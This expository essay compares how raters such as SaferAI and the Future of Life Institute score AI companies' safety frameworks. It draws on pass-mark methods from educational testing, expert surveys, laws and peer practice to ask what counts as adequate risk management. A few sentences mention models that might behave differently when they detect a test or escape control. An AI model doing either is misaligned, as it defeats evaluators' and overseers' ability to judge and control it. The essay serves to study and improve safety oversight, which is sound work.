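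The row of F's records the panel's view that these companies have no credible plan for the most severe danger. That is informative for someone comparing companies with a standard, but it barely helps in choosing between Meta and Mistral.

SaferAI's scores are also low, although its scale has more room at the bottom. Stelling and colleagues report these overall scores for twelve companies' safety frameworks:

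| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score is 18 percent. Under the common school rule that anything below 60 percent is an F, all twelve companies would fail, even though Anthropic's and Cohere's scores differ by 26 points.

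Scores on some of SaferAI's individual criteria also cluster near the bottom of the scale. No company scored above 10 percent for having a process to discover entirely new kinds of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. A criterion on which every company scores zero doesn't help rank them, but a rater measuring the distance from a standard should keep it.

Finer grades recover some of the lost information. The Future of Life Institute's web page gives number values for only the five whole letters, A to F. If the institute had used only those letters and rounded down, its July 2026 results would have looked like the first row here:

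| Format | Results, from Anthropic to Mistral | Different grades |
|---|---|---|
| Whole letters | C, C, C, D, F, F, F, F, F | 3 |
| Letters with plus and minus | C+, C, C, D+, D-, D-, F, F, F | 5 |
| Two decimals | 2.66, 2.28, 2.01 and so on, down to 0.33 | 9 |

The decimals also show that some of the published F's include higher grades from individual panellists. Mistral's overall score of 0.33 means its six domain scores add up to about 1.98. If the institute rounds domain grades down too, Mistral's D- for Information Sharing accounts for less than 1.0 of that. The rest must come from the five domains in which it got an F, so at least one panellist gave it a higher grade in one of them.

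Extra decimal places help only if the graders could tell bad companies from very bad ones. If every panellist gives a company an F, its average is 0.00 to any number of decimals. The rater then needs easier indicators that some of the weak companies meet and others don't. Decimals can also suggest more precision than a small panel can provide. Since the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't calculate a margin of error or tell whether Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud really differ.

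### Why two raters rank the same companies differently

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Five companies appear in both SaferAI's ratings and the institute's December 2025 edition, and the two raters order eight of the ten possible pairs the same way. They disagree on the other two because SaferAI placed Meta ahead of Google DeepMind and xAI, while the institute placed it behind both.

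Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on frameworks alone. They found Meta's framework more explicit about monitoring models after release and about risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could lead to a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's framework relied more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

This is a good explanation for the difference in overall scores and for AI Lab Watch's much larger gap in Google DeepMind's favour, but it can't be a complete one. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's panel also graded safety frameworks as a separate domain, using SaferAI's indicators, and still gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+. By July 2026 the gap had narrowed, with Google DeepMind at a C and Meta at a C-.

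The panel's comments suggest another reason. Reviewers credited Meta with a relatively comprehensive framework but objected that it set the danger level for action too high. SaferAI does not judge how strict a threshold is, so a company that clearly describes a lax one can score well with SaferAI and badly with the panel.

The gap in SaferAI's scores is also small enough to depend on the weights:

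| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |

Google DeepMind would lead 21.4 to 21.1 if risk treatment, which covers safeguards, counted for 35 percent instead of 25 percent and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally. Neither set of weights is obviously right. The two companies are strong in different areas, so their ranking depends mostly on which areas the rater values more.

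G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, placed third with 24 percent. This result needs a different caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The advice may have improved the framework or taught the company what SaferAI looks for, and the score is compatible with both.

The scores also cover documents of different ages. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34 percent for a policy from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The institute's panel graded the newer policy in July and gave it a B-, up from a C+ in December. Yet one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause unilaterally had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel apparently gave more weight to the new policy's detail and its provisions for outside review than to the weaker promise. A reader who cares most about the promise would have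 expected the grade to fall.

### When the measurement changes between editions

Revised criteria can make scores from different editions hard to compare, as in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, which makes it look as though companies became more transparent and then less so.

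But the researchers measured transparency differently each time. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked developers to submit reports, which let them disclose information the researchers would otherwise have missed. In 2025 they introduced new indicators, including some on how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models, and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The 18-point fall therefore reflects different questions and a different group of companies, as well as any real loss of openness.

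A rater can repair such a break by taking the companies that appear in both editions and scoring one year's evidence under both the old and the new criteria. The difference between the two results shows how much of the change in scores comes from the criteria.

The Future of Life Institute kept its indicators mostly stable between December 2025 and July 2026, but its panel and the set of companies that answered its survey changed. Two of the eight panellists left and one joined. xAI answered the survey in December but not in July, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Meta answered in July but not in December, and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32.

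The survey probably explains part of both changes. xAI's largest drops were in Governance and Accountability and in Information Sharing, where much of the evidence comes from companies' own answers and responding to the survey is one of the indicators. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also had substantive complaints about xAI, including gaps in its testing for dangerous capabilities. The published scores do not show how many of the lost points came from worse practices and how many from not answering the survey.

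### A harsh scale or bad practice

A low score can mean that a company manages risk badly or that the rater set the top of the scale very high. If a rater with a hundred equally weighted criteria added a hundred more that no company could meet, every company's percentage would halve. The ranking would stay the same, so readers could not detect the change from the ranking alone.

Low grades can also reflect missing evidence. In Governance and Accountability, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. All three received an F. Meta got a D+ because it had policies that reviewers could examine, even though they criticised it for suppressing dissent. Grading missing evidence strictly encourages companies to disclose more, but it makes an F for a company that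 discloses little hard to compare with a D+ for one that reviewers know has behaved badly.

SaferAI's data allow a partial test of whether its scale is too harsh. Stelling and colleagues calculated a peer ceiling of 54 percent, the score of an imaginary company that matched the best competitor on every criterion. (Their summary gives 51 percent because it lists a ceiling of 28 percent for risk analysis and evaluation, while the full results list 39.) The median company scores 18 percent, so it misses 82 points. Of these, 36 are for commitments that at least one competitor has already put in writing. It is hard to attribute the loss of those 36 points to an overly harsh scale, although a company might struggle to adopt all the commitments at once.

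No company has earned the other 46 points. Some of those points may be for practices that are ordinary in aviation but that AI companies have neglected. Others may require methods that nobody has invented yet. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is partly true of risk analysis, where the ceiling is lowest.

Scoring companies in the older industries from which SaferAI took its criteria would help show which reading is right. If a well-run nuclear operator scored 90 percent on a suitably adapted version, the AI companies' scores of 8 to 34 percent would be strong evidence that they manage risk poorly. If the operator scored 40 percent, much of the AI companies' apparent failure would be due to the strictness of the scale.

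## Setting an adequacy line when experts disagree

A rater needs an adequacy line to say whether a company's safety practices are good enough, and most of the scorecards don't include one. Test designers have worked on the same problem for decades. For example, someone has to decide how many questions a future nurse must answer correctly, because the number can't be derived from the test itself.

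Gregory Cizek's *Setting Passing Scores* (1996), a teaching text, quotes a distinction by the measurement specialist Michael Kane that matches the one between an adequacy line and a cut score. For a nursing exam, test designers first try to describe a barely adequate nurse and then work out what score that nurse would get.

### How judges set a pass mark

William Angoff described the best-known procedure for setting a pass mark in 1971. Each judge on a panel imagines a barely competent candidate and estimates, for every question, the probability that this candidate would answer it correctly. The probabilities add up to the number of correct answers the judge expects, which is that judge's pass mark. The panel's pass mark is the average of the judges' pass marks.

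Cizek gives an example with thirteen judges and ten questions. The table shows the final estimates of the most lenient judge and the strictest one, in percent, beside the panel's averages.

| Question | Most lenient judge | Strictest judge | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 90 | 88.5 |
| 2 | 80 | 90 | 80.8 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | 75.4 |
| 4 | 70 | 80 | 72.3 |
| 5 | 70 | 70 | 72.3 |
| 6 | 50 | 90 | 70.0 |
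| 7 | 50 | 80 | 70.8 |
| 8 | 70 | 80 | 71.5 |
| 9 | 60 | 80 | 70.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 60 | 66.9 |
| Expected correct answers | 6.3 | 7.9 | 7.4 |

The panel's mark is 7.4, so a candidate needs eight correct answers to pass. Someone with seven correct answers fails, although three of the thirteen judges set their own marks at 7.0 or lower.

The judges had been further apart in an earlier round, when their marks ran from 5.7 to 8.2. Extra rounds usually let judges compare their estimates with their colleagues'. The standard deviation of the marks fell from 0.69 to 0.47 questions between the two rounds. Ricker treats this spread as a measure of how uncertain the cut score is, but it is an imperfect measure because judges can move closer together either by learning something or by giving in to the majority.

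A rater could use the same procedure for AI companies. Judges would imagine a company whose risk management is only just adequate and estimate its score on each criterion. A judge might expect such a company to score 90 percent on its commitment to halt development, 60 percent on risk tolerance and 50 percent on internal audit. If the three counted equally, the judge's line would be their average, 67 percent.

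The hard part of using Angoff's method to grade AI companies is imagining a company that is just safe enough. In 1993 a report for the National Academy of Education called the method "fundamentally flawed", partly because judges seemed unable to form a stable picture of a borderline candidate. Cizek considered this criticism largely untested. But it is more worrying for grading AI companies than for grading pupils, because a teacher has met hundreds of borderline pupils, while AI experts have never seen a developer they all agree is just safe enough.

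### Whether every pass mark is arbitrary

Glass argued in 1978 that all such methods are arbitrary or rest on arbitrary premises. A panel can agree on a number, but nothing in psychology identifies a point at which competence turns into incompetence. He cited an experiment in which Andrews and Hecht had the same eight judges set a pass mark for one professional examination by two methods. In Ebel's method, judges sort the questions by difficulty and relevance and estimate a borderline candidate's success in each group. This gave a pass mark of 69 percent. In Nedelsky's method, judges cross out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate would recognise and assume the candidate guesses among the rest. This gave 46 percent. With some assumptions about how scores were distributed, Glass estimated that 7 percent of candidates would pass at the higher mark and 63 percent at the lower one.

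A known defect in Nedelsky's method probably explains part of the gap. A candidate who can't rule out every wrong answer has to guess between at least two options, so the method allows no probability between 50 and 100 percent. Shepard reports in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (1980) that studies have consistently found that it gives lower marks than similar methods. But this doesn't fully answer Glass, because even a panel that avoids defective methods has to choose among several respectable ones.

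Glass wanted educators to judge whether performance was improving or declining rather than whether it was good enough. He described a school district in Florida that adopted a new definition of intellectual disability in 1975, apparently without checking how many pupils it would affect. Many pupils moved into regular classes whose teachers had no training or materials for them, and the district restored the old definition after a chaotic month. Glass thought the district should have moved a few pupils, watched what happened and then continued. He admitted that his approach raises a similar question about how much improvement is enough.

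James Popham and others replied that a pass mark can depend on judgment without being capricious. A town council can use stopping distances and accident records to explain why a speed limit of 30 miles per hour is reasonable and 80 is not, even though it can't derive 30, rather than 28, from the laws of physics. Similarly, nobody can prove that a cut score of 7.4 is correct, but a panel can give reasons for its estimates and other people can find mistakes in them.

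Shepard accepted the reply but did not think it refuted Glass. Candidates just above and just below a pass mark are almost indistinguishable, however carefully a panel chose the mark. She also agreed that a flawed standard can be better than none, but only where someone has to make a pass-or-fail decision anyway and the standard's benefits outweigh the harm of misclassifying people.

For AI companies, somebody often does have to make such a decision. A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and a hospital has to decide whether to sign a contract. If the rater refuses to say what is adequate, they will draw their own line, probably with less information. Glass's preference for measuring improvement is also less suitable here than in schools. Better reading scores are good in themselves, but a company can improve its safeguards while the dangers of its models grow faster.

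Part of the disagreement over any line is about values. Zieky and Perie explain in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that raising a pass mark fails more people who deserve to pass, while lowering it passes more people who deserve to fail. Passing an incompetent airline pilot is obviously the worse error, but reasonable people disagree about which error is worse for school pupils. Wrongly passing an AI developer resembles wrongly passing a pilot because other people bear much of the harm. But wrongly failing a developer also does harm, such as delaying a useful medical tool, and two experts who agree on every fact could weigh these harms differently.

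### Limiting the failure rate

Examiners sometimes discover that a carefully chosen pass mark would fail almost everyone. The Dutch psychologist Willem Hofstee proposed a compromise that limits both the pass mark and the number of failures. Each judge gives four numbers:

- the lowest acceptable pass mark, even if every student reaches it
- the highest acceptable pass mark, even if no student reaches it
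- the lowest acceptable failure rate
- the highest acceptable failure rate

Suppose the judges' average answers are a mark between 50 and 70 and a failure rate between 5 and 25 percent. On a graph, the examiners draw a line from the strictest mark with the fewest failures (70 and 5 percent) to the most lenient mark with the most failures (50 and 25 percent). Along this line,

pass mark = 75 − failure rate.

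They then use the real results to find the mark that equals 75 minus the percentage of students who scored below it. If 15 percent of students scored below 60, the pass mark is 60, because 75 − 15 = 60. If the exam was harder and 22 percent scored below 53, the pass mark is 53. The method is partly relative because a student's chance of passing depends on how the others did, but the mark can't fall below 50.

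Hofstee's method would not work on the current scores of AI companies. Suppose a panel wanted the cut score on SaferAI's ratings to be between 50 and 70 percent and was willing to fail between 10 and 60 percent of companies. The best of the twelve companies scored 34 percent, so every company would fail at any cut score in the panel's range, and the method would give no result. Cizek lists this as a known drawback. The panel would have to accept a much lower cut score or let every company fail.

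The compromise assumes that some candidates are good enough. That is sensible for a school, where most pupils have learned something and an exam that everyone fails is probably a bad one. But a rater of AI companies is trying to find out whether any of them is good enough.

Zieky and Perie argue that all cut scores ultimately rest on some idea of what people can do. For example, nobody would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes to count as proficient in physical education. This reasoning works for a fitness test but can mislead in safety. Even if no company can reliably control a certain kind of system, it may still be correct to require companies to control it before releasing it.

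### Asking AI experts

A rater could start by asking AI experts what companies should do. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The respondents rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the average rating was 1.39. For a typical practice, 85 percent agreed and fewer than 5 percent disagreed. For each of seven practices, including third-party audits of models and tests for dangerous capabilities, 98 percent agreed.

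The survey is now more than three years old, but raters can still use its finding that respondents from AI companies agreed with the practices more strongly on average (1.54) than those from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). A company therefore can't easily dismiss the practices as demands from outsiders who don't understand the business.

The respondents were probably more sympathetic to safety measures than the field as a whole, since the researchers chose them for their work on safety and governance. The researchers also drew many of the statements from what companies already did or planned to do. The median respondent finished the survey in eleven minutes, which is enough time to endorse audits but not to specify what an audit should involve.

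The main limitation for anyone who wants an adequacy line is that experts who agree on a list of practices can still disagree about whether a company is doing enough. Nearly everyone agreed that companies should commission third-party audits, but that doesn't establish how much access the auditors need, how long they should have, or whether a bad result must stop a release. A company that gives an outside tester a week with a finished model and one that opens its internal records for six months could both claim to follow the practice.

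A later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024), asked 76 experts about 27 measures. One was "intolerable risk thresholds", limits set by a third party that would immediately halt development or deployment if a model crossed them. Between 51 and 78 percent agreed that these would reduce risk, depending on the kind of risk, and 97 percent thought them technically feasible. This is considerable support for having a line, but the survey did not ask where it should be. The questions also assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would supervise them. Three of the study's six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has its own scorecard.

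In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 kinds of risk was to cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, in the five years to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers in later rounds. If companies and governments continued their existing practices, the average estimate was at least 10 percent for 18 of the risks. With practical safety measures in place, it was still above 10 percent for five risks and above 5 percent for all 24.

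Many people would consider even a 5 percent chance of a million deaths unacceptable, so these numbers support the view that current practice is inadequate. But they are harder to interpret because a $100 billion loss also counts as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent, and they describe the results as summaries of belief rather than measured frequencies. They also did not ask how much each practice would reduce the risk, which a rater would need to know to turn a probability into a requirement.

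An average can also hide wide disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, cites prominent researchers whose estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI range from near zero to 99 percent. Someone at the low end may think a company's present safeguards are more than sufficient, while someone at the high end may think no company should be building such systems.

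A survey to set the adequacy line would have to borrow from the Angoff method, describing several levels of each practice and asking experts which level a barely adequate company would reach. Alaga and colleagues already suggest using surveys and Delphi studies to grade companies' safety frameworks, and a rater could use the same panels to decide what grade is good enough.

### Borrowing from other dangerous industries

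Nuclear power, aviation and banking have older methods for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. In 2025 Siméon Campos and colleagues combined these methods with emerging practice in AI, and SaferAI derived its 65 criteria from the result. Stelling and colleagues, including Campos, explain how the parts fit together.

A company first states how much risk it will tolerate. It then models how its AI could lead to harm and chooses measurable signs of danger and of protection, which Campos and colleagues call key risk indicators and key control indicators. Each level of danger requires a matching level of protection. For example, a company might decide that once its AI helps beginners complete half the steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure, its filters must block 99 percent of requests for such help. The company has to use its risk model to show why 99 percent is enough, and it should leave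 a safety margin in case the AI is more capable than the tests suggest. If the company can't reach the required protection, it pauses.

This approach doesn't depend on consensus among AI experts. Engineers in older industries worked out much of it over decades, often after fatal accidents. People who live near a data centre or use a chatbot may reasonably expect the same care as people who live near a reactor. Under this approach, a company must also explain why a safeguard is sufficient, which a list of good practices doesn't require.

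The usual objection is that AI risk management is too young to be held to aviation's standard. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural at this stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that most existing standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose systems and cover narrower ones. It also finds that there is no stable scientific consensus on the newer systems and that some emerging safety practices fit poorly with established risk management. Aircraft designers have long records of how often parts fail, but an AI developer has no such record for a model released last month, and the model might behave differently when it detects a test.

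The objection excuses companies for some of the missing points, but it doesn't make their practices adequate. Older industries could learn from accidents that were terrible but limited. Stelling and colleagues argue that some AI harms could be global or irreversible, in which case companies may need to be more careful in advance than early airlines were.

The field's youth is also a better excuse for some gaps than for others. Estimating the probability that a model will help someone make a biological weapon may require new science, but companies can already appoint a senior executive responsible for risk, and the median company scored zero on that criterion. A rater could mark the practices that companies can copy today separately from those that still need research, so that readers know which failures are choices.

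Even then, the older industries only show what a company should have in place. Somebody still has to decide what percentage of the whole scorecard counts as passing.

### Stating an acceptable level of risk

A risk tolerance is the most literal adequacy line, because it sets how likely and how severe a harm the company will accept. For instance, a company could promise to keep the yearly chance that its models contribute to an attack that kills a thousand people below 1 in 10,000. If the risk is higher, the company is inadequate by that standard, however many good practices it has.

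An invented calculation shows how such a number leads to a requirement. Suppose one expert thinks that, without safeguards, there is a 2 percent chance each year that a capable group will seek the model's help with an attack, and a 10 percent chance that the help would make the attack succeed. The yearly risk is

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 20 in 10,000.

If one expert estimates the risk without safeguards at 20 in 10,000, the safeguards must prevent 95 percent of it to bring it down to 1 in 10,000. Another expert thinks the risk without safeguards is only 2 in 10,000, so preventing half of it would be enough. The two experts accept the same tolerance but still disagree about what the company has to do. They can now see that they disagree about the likelihood of an attack, and can look for evidence on it.

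Stelling and colleagues give two further reasons for stating a tolerance. A company that doesn't state one still chooses a level of risk when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't examine that choice. A written tolerance also makes it obvious if the company later relaxes its standard. Yet all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining their risk tolerance. Their frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them.

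Companies have understandable reasons to avoid putting a number on acceptable risk. The underlying estimates are uncertain, and a precise figure could make them look more reliable than they are. Lawyers may also worry about a document accepting a stated chance of a thousand deaths, because victims' families would quote it in court after a disaster. A vague policy avoids this embarrassment but doesn't reduce the risk of a disaster.

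A more serious objection is that a company shouldn't set the limit alone. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged that users and the general public are the most vulnerable to AI risks, and that developers and governments are the most responsible for reducing them. A company that gets the profits while other people bear much of the danger may tolerate more risk than they would.

Even if each company stays within its own limit, the risks can add up. If nine companies each run a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and the risks are independent, the total yearly risk is about 9 in 10,000. An acceptable level of risk for the public would have to cover the whole industry and leave room for new competitors.

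Experts disagree on what counts as a catastrophe. Alaga and colleagues set the threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, and call it somewhat arbitrary. Saeri and colleagues use one million deaths or the same $100 billion. Taken literally, the first threshold equates each death with $10 million and the second with $100,000. Neither team meant to put a price on life, but a company's obligations would be very different depending on which threshold it adopted.

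### Requirements in law

Legislators can set a line while experts still disagree, as they do with speed limits. They also answer to voters, including the people who would be harmed, so they have a better claim than a company or a rater to decide how much danger the public must accept. Current AI laws mostly leave that decision to the companies.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies some reason to keep their commitments, but it also encourages them to commit to less. If one company commits to stop at a low level of danger and another makes no such commitment, only the first can break the law by continuing past that level.

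The European Union's code of practice is more demanding about content. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that sign must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria. They must also define and justify when a risk is acceptable, and proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable. A company can fail these requirements even while following its own policy. But the code sets no common numerical threshold for acceptable risk, so each company proposes its own and the AI Office has to judge whether the justification is good enough.

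New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts already use reasonableness to decide negligence cases against drivers and doctors, so they could have developed an adequacy line for AI case by case. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The amended version dropped the prohibition and relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports.

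Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual outside audit starting in 2028. An auditor can discover that a company has ignored its own policy, which outsiders reading public documents often can't. But an audit needs a standard, and if the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework can pass.

For a rater, breaking any of these laws is good evidence that a company is below the line, while obeying them proves much less.

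### Grading without an agreed line

Even if experts never agree, a rater can still publish a useful judgment by stating which of its anchors count as adequate and why, preferably before anyone sees the companies' scores. Nedelsky gave teachers similar advice in 1954, because examiners who already know the results may be tempted to move the pass mark to fit those results.

The rater can also show how much its reviewers disagree. Suppose ten reviewers each draw their own adequacy line on SaferAI's scale, at 25, 30, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 and 80 percent. Anthropic's 34 percent and OpenAI's 33 percent each meet the two lowest lines, and Google DeepMind's 20 percent meets none. "Two of ten reviewers consider this adequate" is easier to interpret than 34 percent, and it makes the disagreement visible. The Future of Life Institute could publish its reviewers' lines this way without revealing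 who drew which.

Toxicologists solved a similar problem in the 1920s. Glass recounts that they searched for a "minimal lethal dose", just enough to kill an animal of a given species, until J. W. Trevan pointed out in 1927 that no such dose exists, because animals differ. Glass used the story to argue against the idea of minimal competence. But Trevan also proposed a replacement, the median lethal dose, which kills half the animals, and toxicologists still use it. A rater could likewise report the score at which half its reviewers would call a company adequate, which is 50 percent in the invented panel.

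An average or a median still depends on who is on the panel. Richard Jaeger, another measurement specialist, recommended asking each group with a legitimate interest in a test separately and using the lowest of the groups' median pass marks. As Cizek points out, that choice implies a view about which mistakes are worse. Taking the lowest mark protects pupils from failing unfairly. A rater of AI companies who was more worried about passing a dangerous one would take the highest, though this would let the strictest group decide for everyone. The rater could avoid choosing by publishing separate lines for company engineers, independent researchers and members of the public.

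Finally, a rater can grade a company against several standards. A company might comply with SB 53, follow 40 of the 50 practices in the survey by Schuett and colleagues, and have no stated risk tolerance. A regulator, a hospital and a worried citizen could each look at the result that matters to them. The company would probably advertise only its legal compliance, so the rater should print the results together instead of giving a separate badge for each.

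## Using the practice of peers as the standard

A rater that has no agreed threshold for adequate safety can look at what companies already do. If one company commits to a yearly outside audit, its competitors can't easily claim that doing so is impossible. This standard falls between absolute and relative grading. The rater compares each company with a list of practices, as in absolute grading, but the list is drawn from what its competitors already do.

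### The peer ceiling

To calculate SaferAI's peer ceiling, Stelling and colleagues take the highest score that any company earned on each criterion and combine these scores using their usual weights. An invented example with two companies and three criteria shows the steps:

| Criterion | Weight | Company A | Company B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to pause | 40% | 75 | 25 | 75 |
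| Testing schedule | 40% | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Internal audit | 20% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Weighted total | | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The peer ceiling is

(0.4 × 75) + (0.4 × 50) + (0.2 × 50) = 60.

Both companies score 40, and either could reach 60 by copying the other wherever the other does better.

The real ceiling of 54 percent is three times the median score, and even Anthropic, the leader, could gain 20 points by copying its competitors. The room for improvement varies by dimension:

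| Dimension | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |

The ceiling is highest for governance, probably because companies can borrow risk committees and auditors from banking or aviation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the main problem in governance is that few companies use the good practices that already exist, whereas risk analysis may still need new methods.

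Some of the best commitments come from companies with less advanced models. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. G42, for example, scored 90 percent both for its management risk committee and for promising yearly external audits. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90 percent for committing to test its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

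These examples show that a company can write such commitments, which is weaker evidence than showing that it can keep them. A promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability is easy to make if the company's models are nowhere near that level. Stelling and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that a practice that works at one company may not work at another. The calculation also tends to overstate the ceiling slightly. If graders are sometimes too generous and sometimes too harsh, the highest of twelve scores will tend to be one that was too generous.

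Reaching the ceiling would not make a company's practices adequate either. The company would still be far short of SaferAI's benchmark, and it would lack a clear limit on the risk it accepts, because no competitor has clearly set one.

### A floor built from existing defences

The research nonprofit FAR.AI uses peer practice to set a minimum. In July 2026 it published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The standard lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand, and includes only those that developers already know how to stop. FAR.AI built it entirely from defences that at least some developers run in their products.

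After testing four models, FAR.AI concluded that weak security is "a choice, not a limit of technology". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack FAR.AI tried, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

This is better evidence of feasibility than the peer ceiling, because the defences are in use and not just described in a policy document. But the standard covers much less. A company could meet it without an internal audit, a plan for controlling more advanced systems or a limit on the risk it accepts.

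A failure is also more informative than a pass. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that competitors can already stop. Passing shows only that a model stopped the attacks on the list, which FAR.AI warns does not make it secure. A government could sensibly refuse to buy models that fail, but it would need more evidence before trusting those that pass.

FAR.AI based its standard on developers' practice, but each published version is a fixed requirement, so a developer can't lower it by removing one of its own defences. FAR.AI says it will raise the standard as attacks and defences develop. SaferAI's peer ceiling is less stable, because it would fall if SaferAI recalculated it after a leading company had weakened its policy.

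### When a whole industry lags

American courts considered whether to use peer practice as the standard long before AI. In March 1928, the tugs Montrose and Hooper were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. With one, its master would have heard a forecast of worse weather and could have sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, as four other tows did. But only one coastal line supplied its tugs with radios, so the tugs' owner had followed normal practice.

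Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must decide what care requires. He added that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." *The T.J. Hooper*, a case brief for students by the economist Jim Whitney, reproduces the main passage.

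Hand didn't need to go that far to decide the case. Radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and some tugs already had them. He could therefore say that the people who thought radios necessary were right and the others were "too slack". The peer ceiling supports the same kind of criticism. If G42 can promise a yearly external audit, a much richer company needs a good reason not to.

Hand's broader principle applies to precautions that every company neglects. All twelve companies in SaferAI's ratings scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. A company judged only against its peers loses nothing by omitting this commitment, yet making it requires no scientific discovery. A rater could reasonably decide that universal neglect is no excuse here. It would be harsher to fail a company for lacking a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, just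 as it would have been harsh to blame a tug's owner in 1928 for not having radar.

A federal court in Ohio read Hand more narrowly in a 1972 securities case, which the legal database vLex quotes. It said that courts override an industry's custom only when later technology shows the custom to be negligent. Even on this reading, custom gives an AI company little protection, because better safeguards keep appearing.

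### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a company relax a safety commitment if competitors do not keep a similar one. SaferAI and FAR.AI build their standards from the most careful companies, but under a competitor clause the least careful company can matter most. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined thirteen safety frameworks and found that at least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, assessed risk relative to competitors' models, sometimes only implicitly.

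These companies measure marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to the existing danger. Absolute risk is the total danger. A company can truthfully report a low marginal risk even when the absolute risk is very high.

OpenAI has the most explicit clause, which qualifies its promise not to deploy highly dangerous models without sufficient safeguards. When OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions:

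- It must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it lets a competitor set the minimum level of care. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

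In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google makes comparison with its peers part of its ordinary decision about whether a risk is acceptable. One factor is what safeguards other public models have. Google reasons that if similarly capable models have few, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It can also accept its protection against model theft if this matches what others apply to similar models. Google could therefore meet this condition with poor security if every other company's security were also poor.

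Google lists competitors' deployment safeguards as a factor for misuse, but not when a model could automate AI research or pursue goals of its own. The distinction makes sense because a terrorist who can't use one model may use another, while a competitor's carelessness doesn't make Google's model less likely to escape control.

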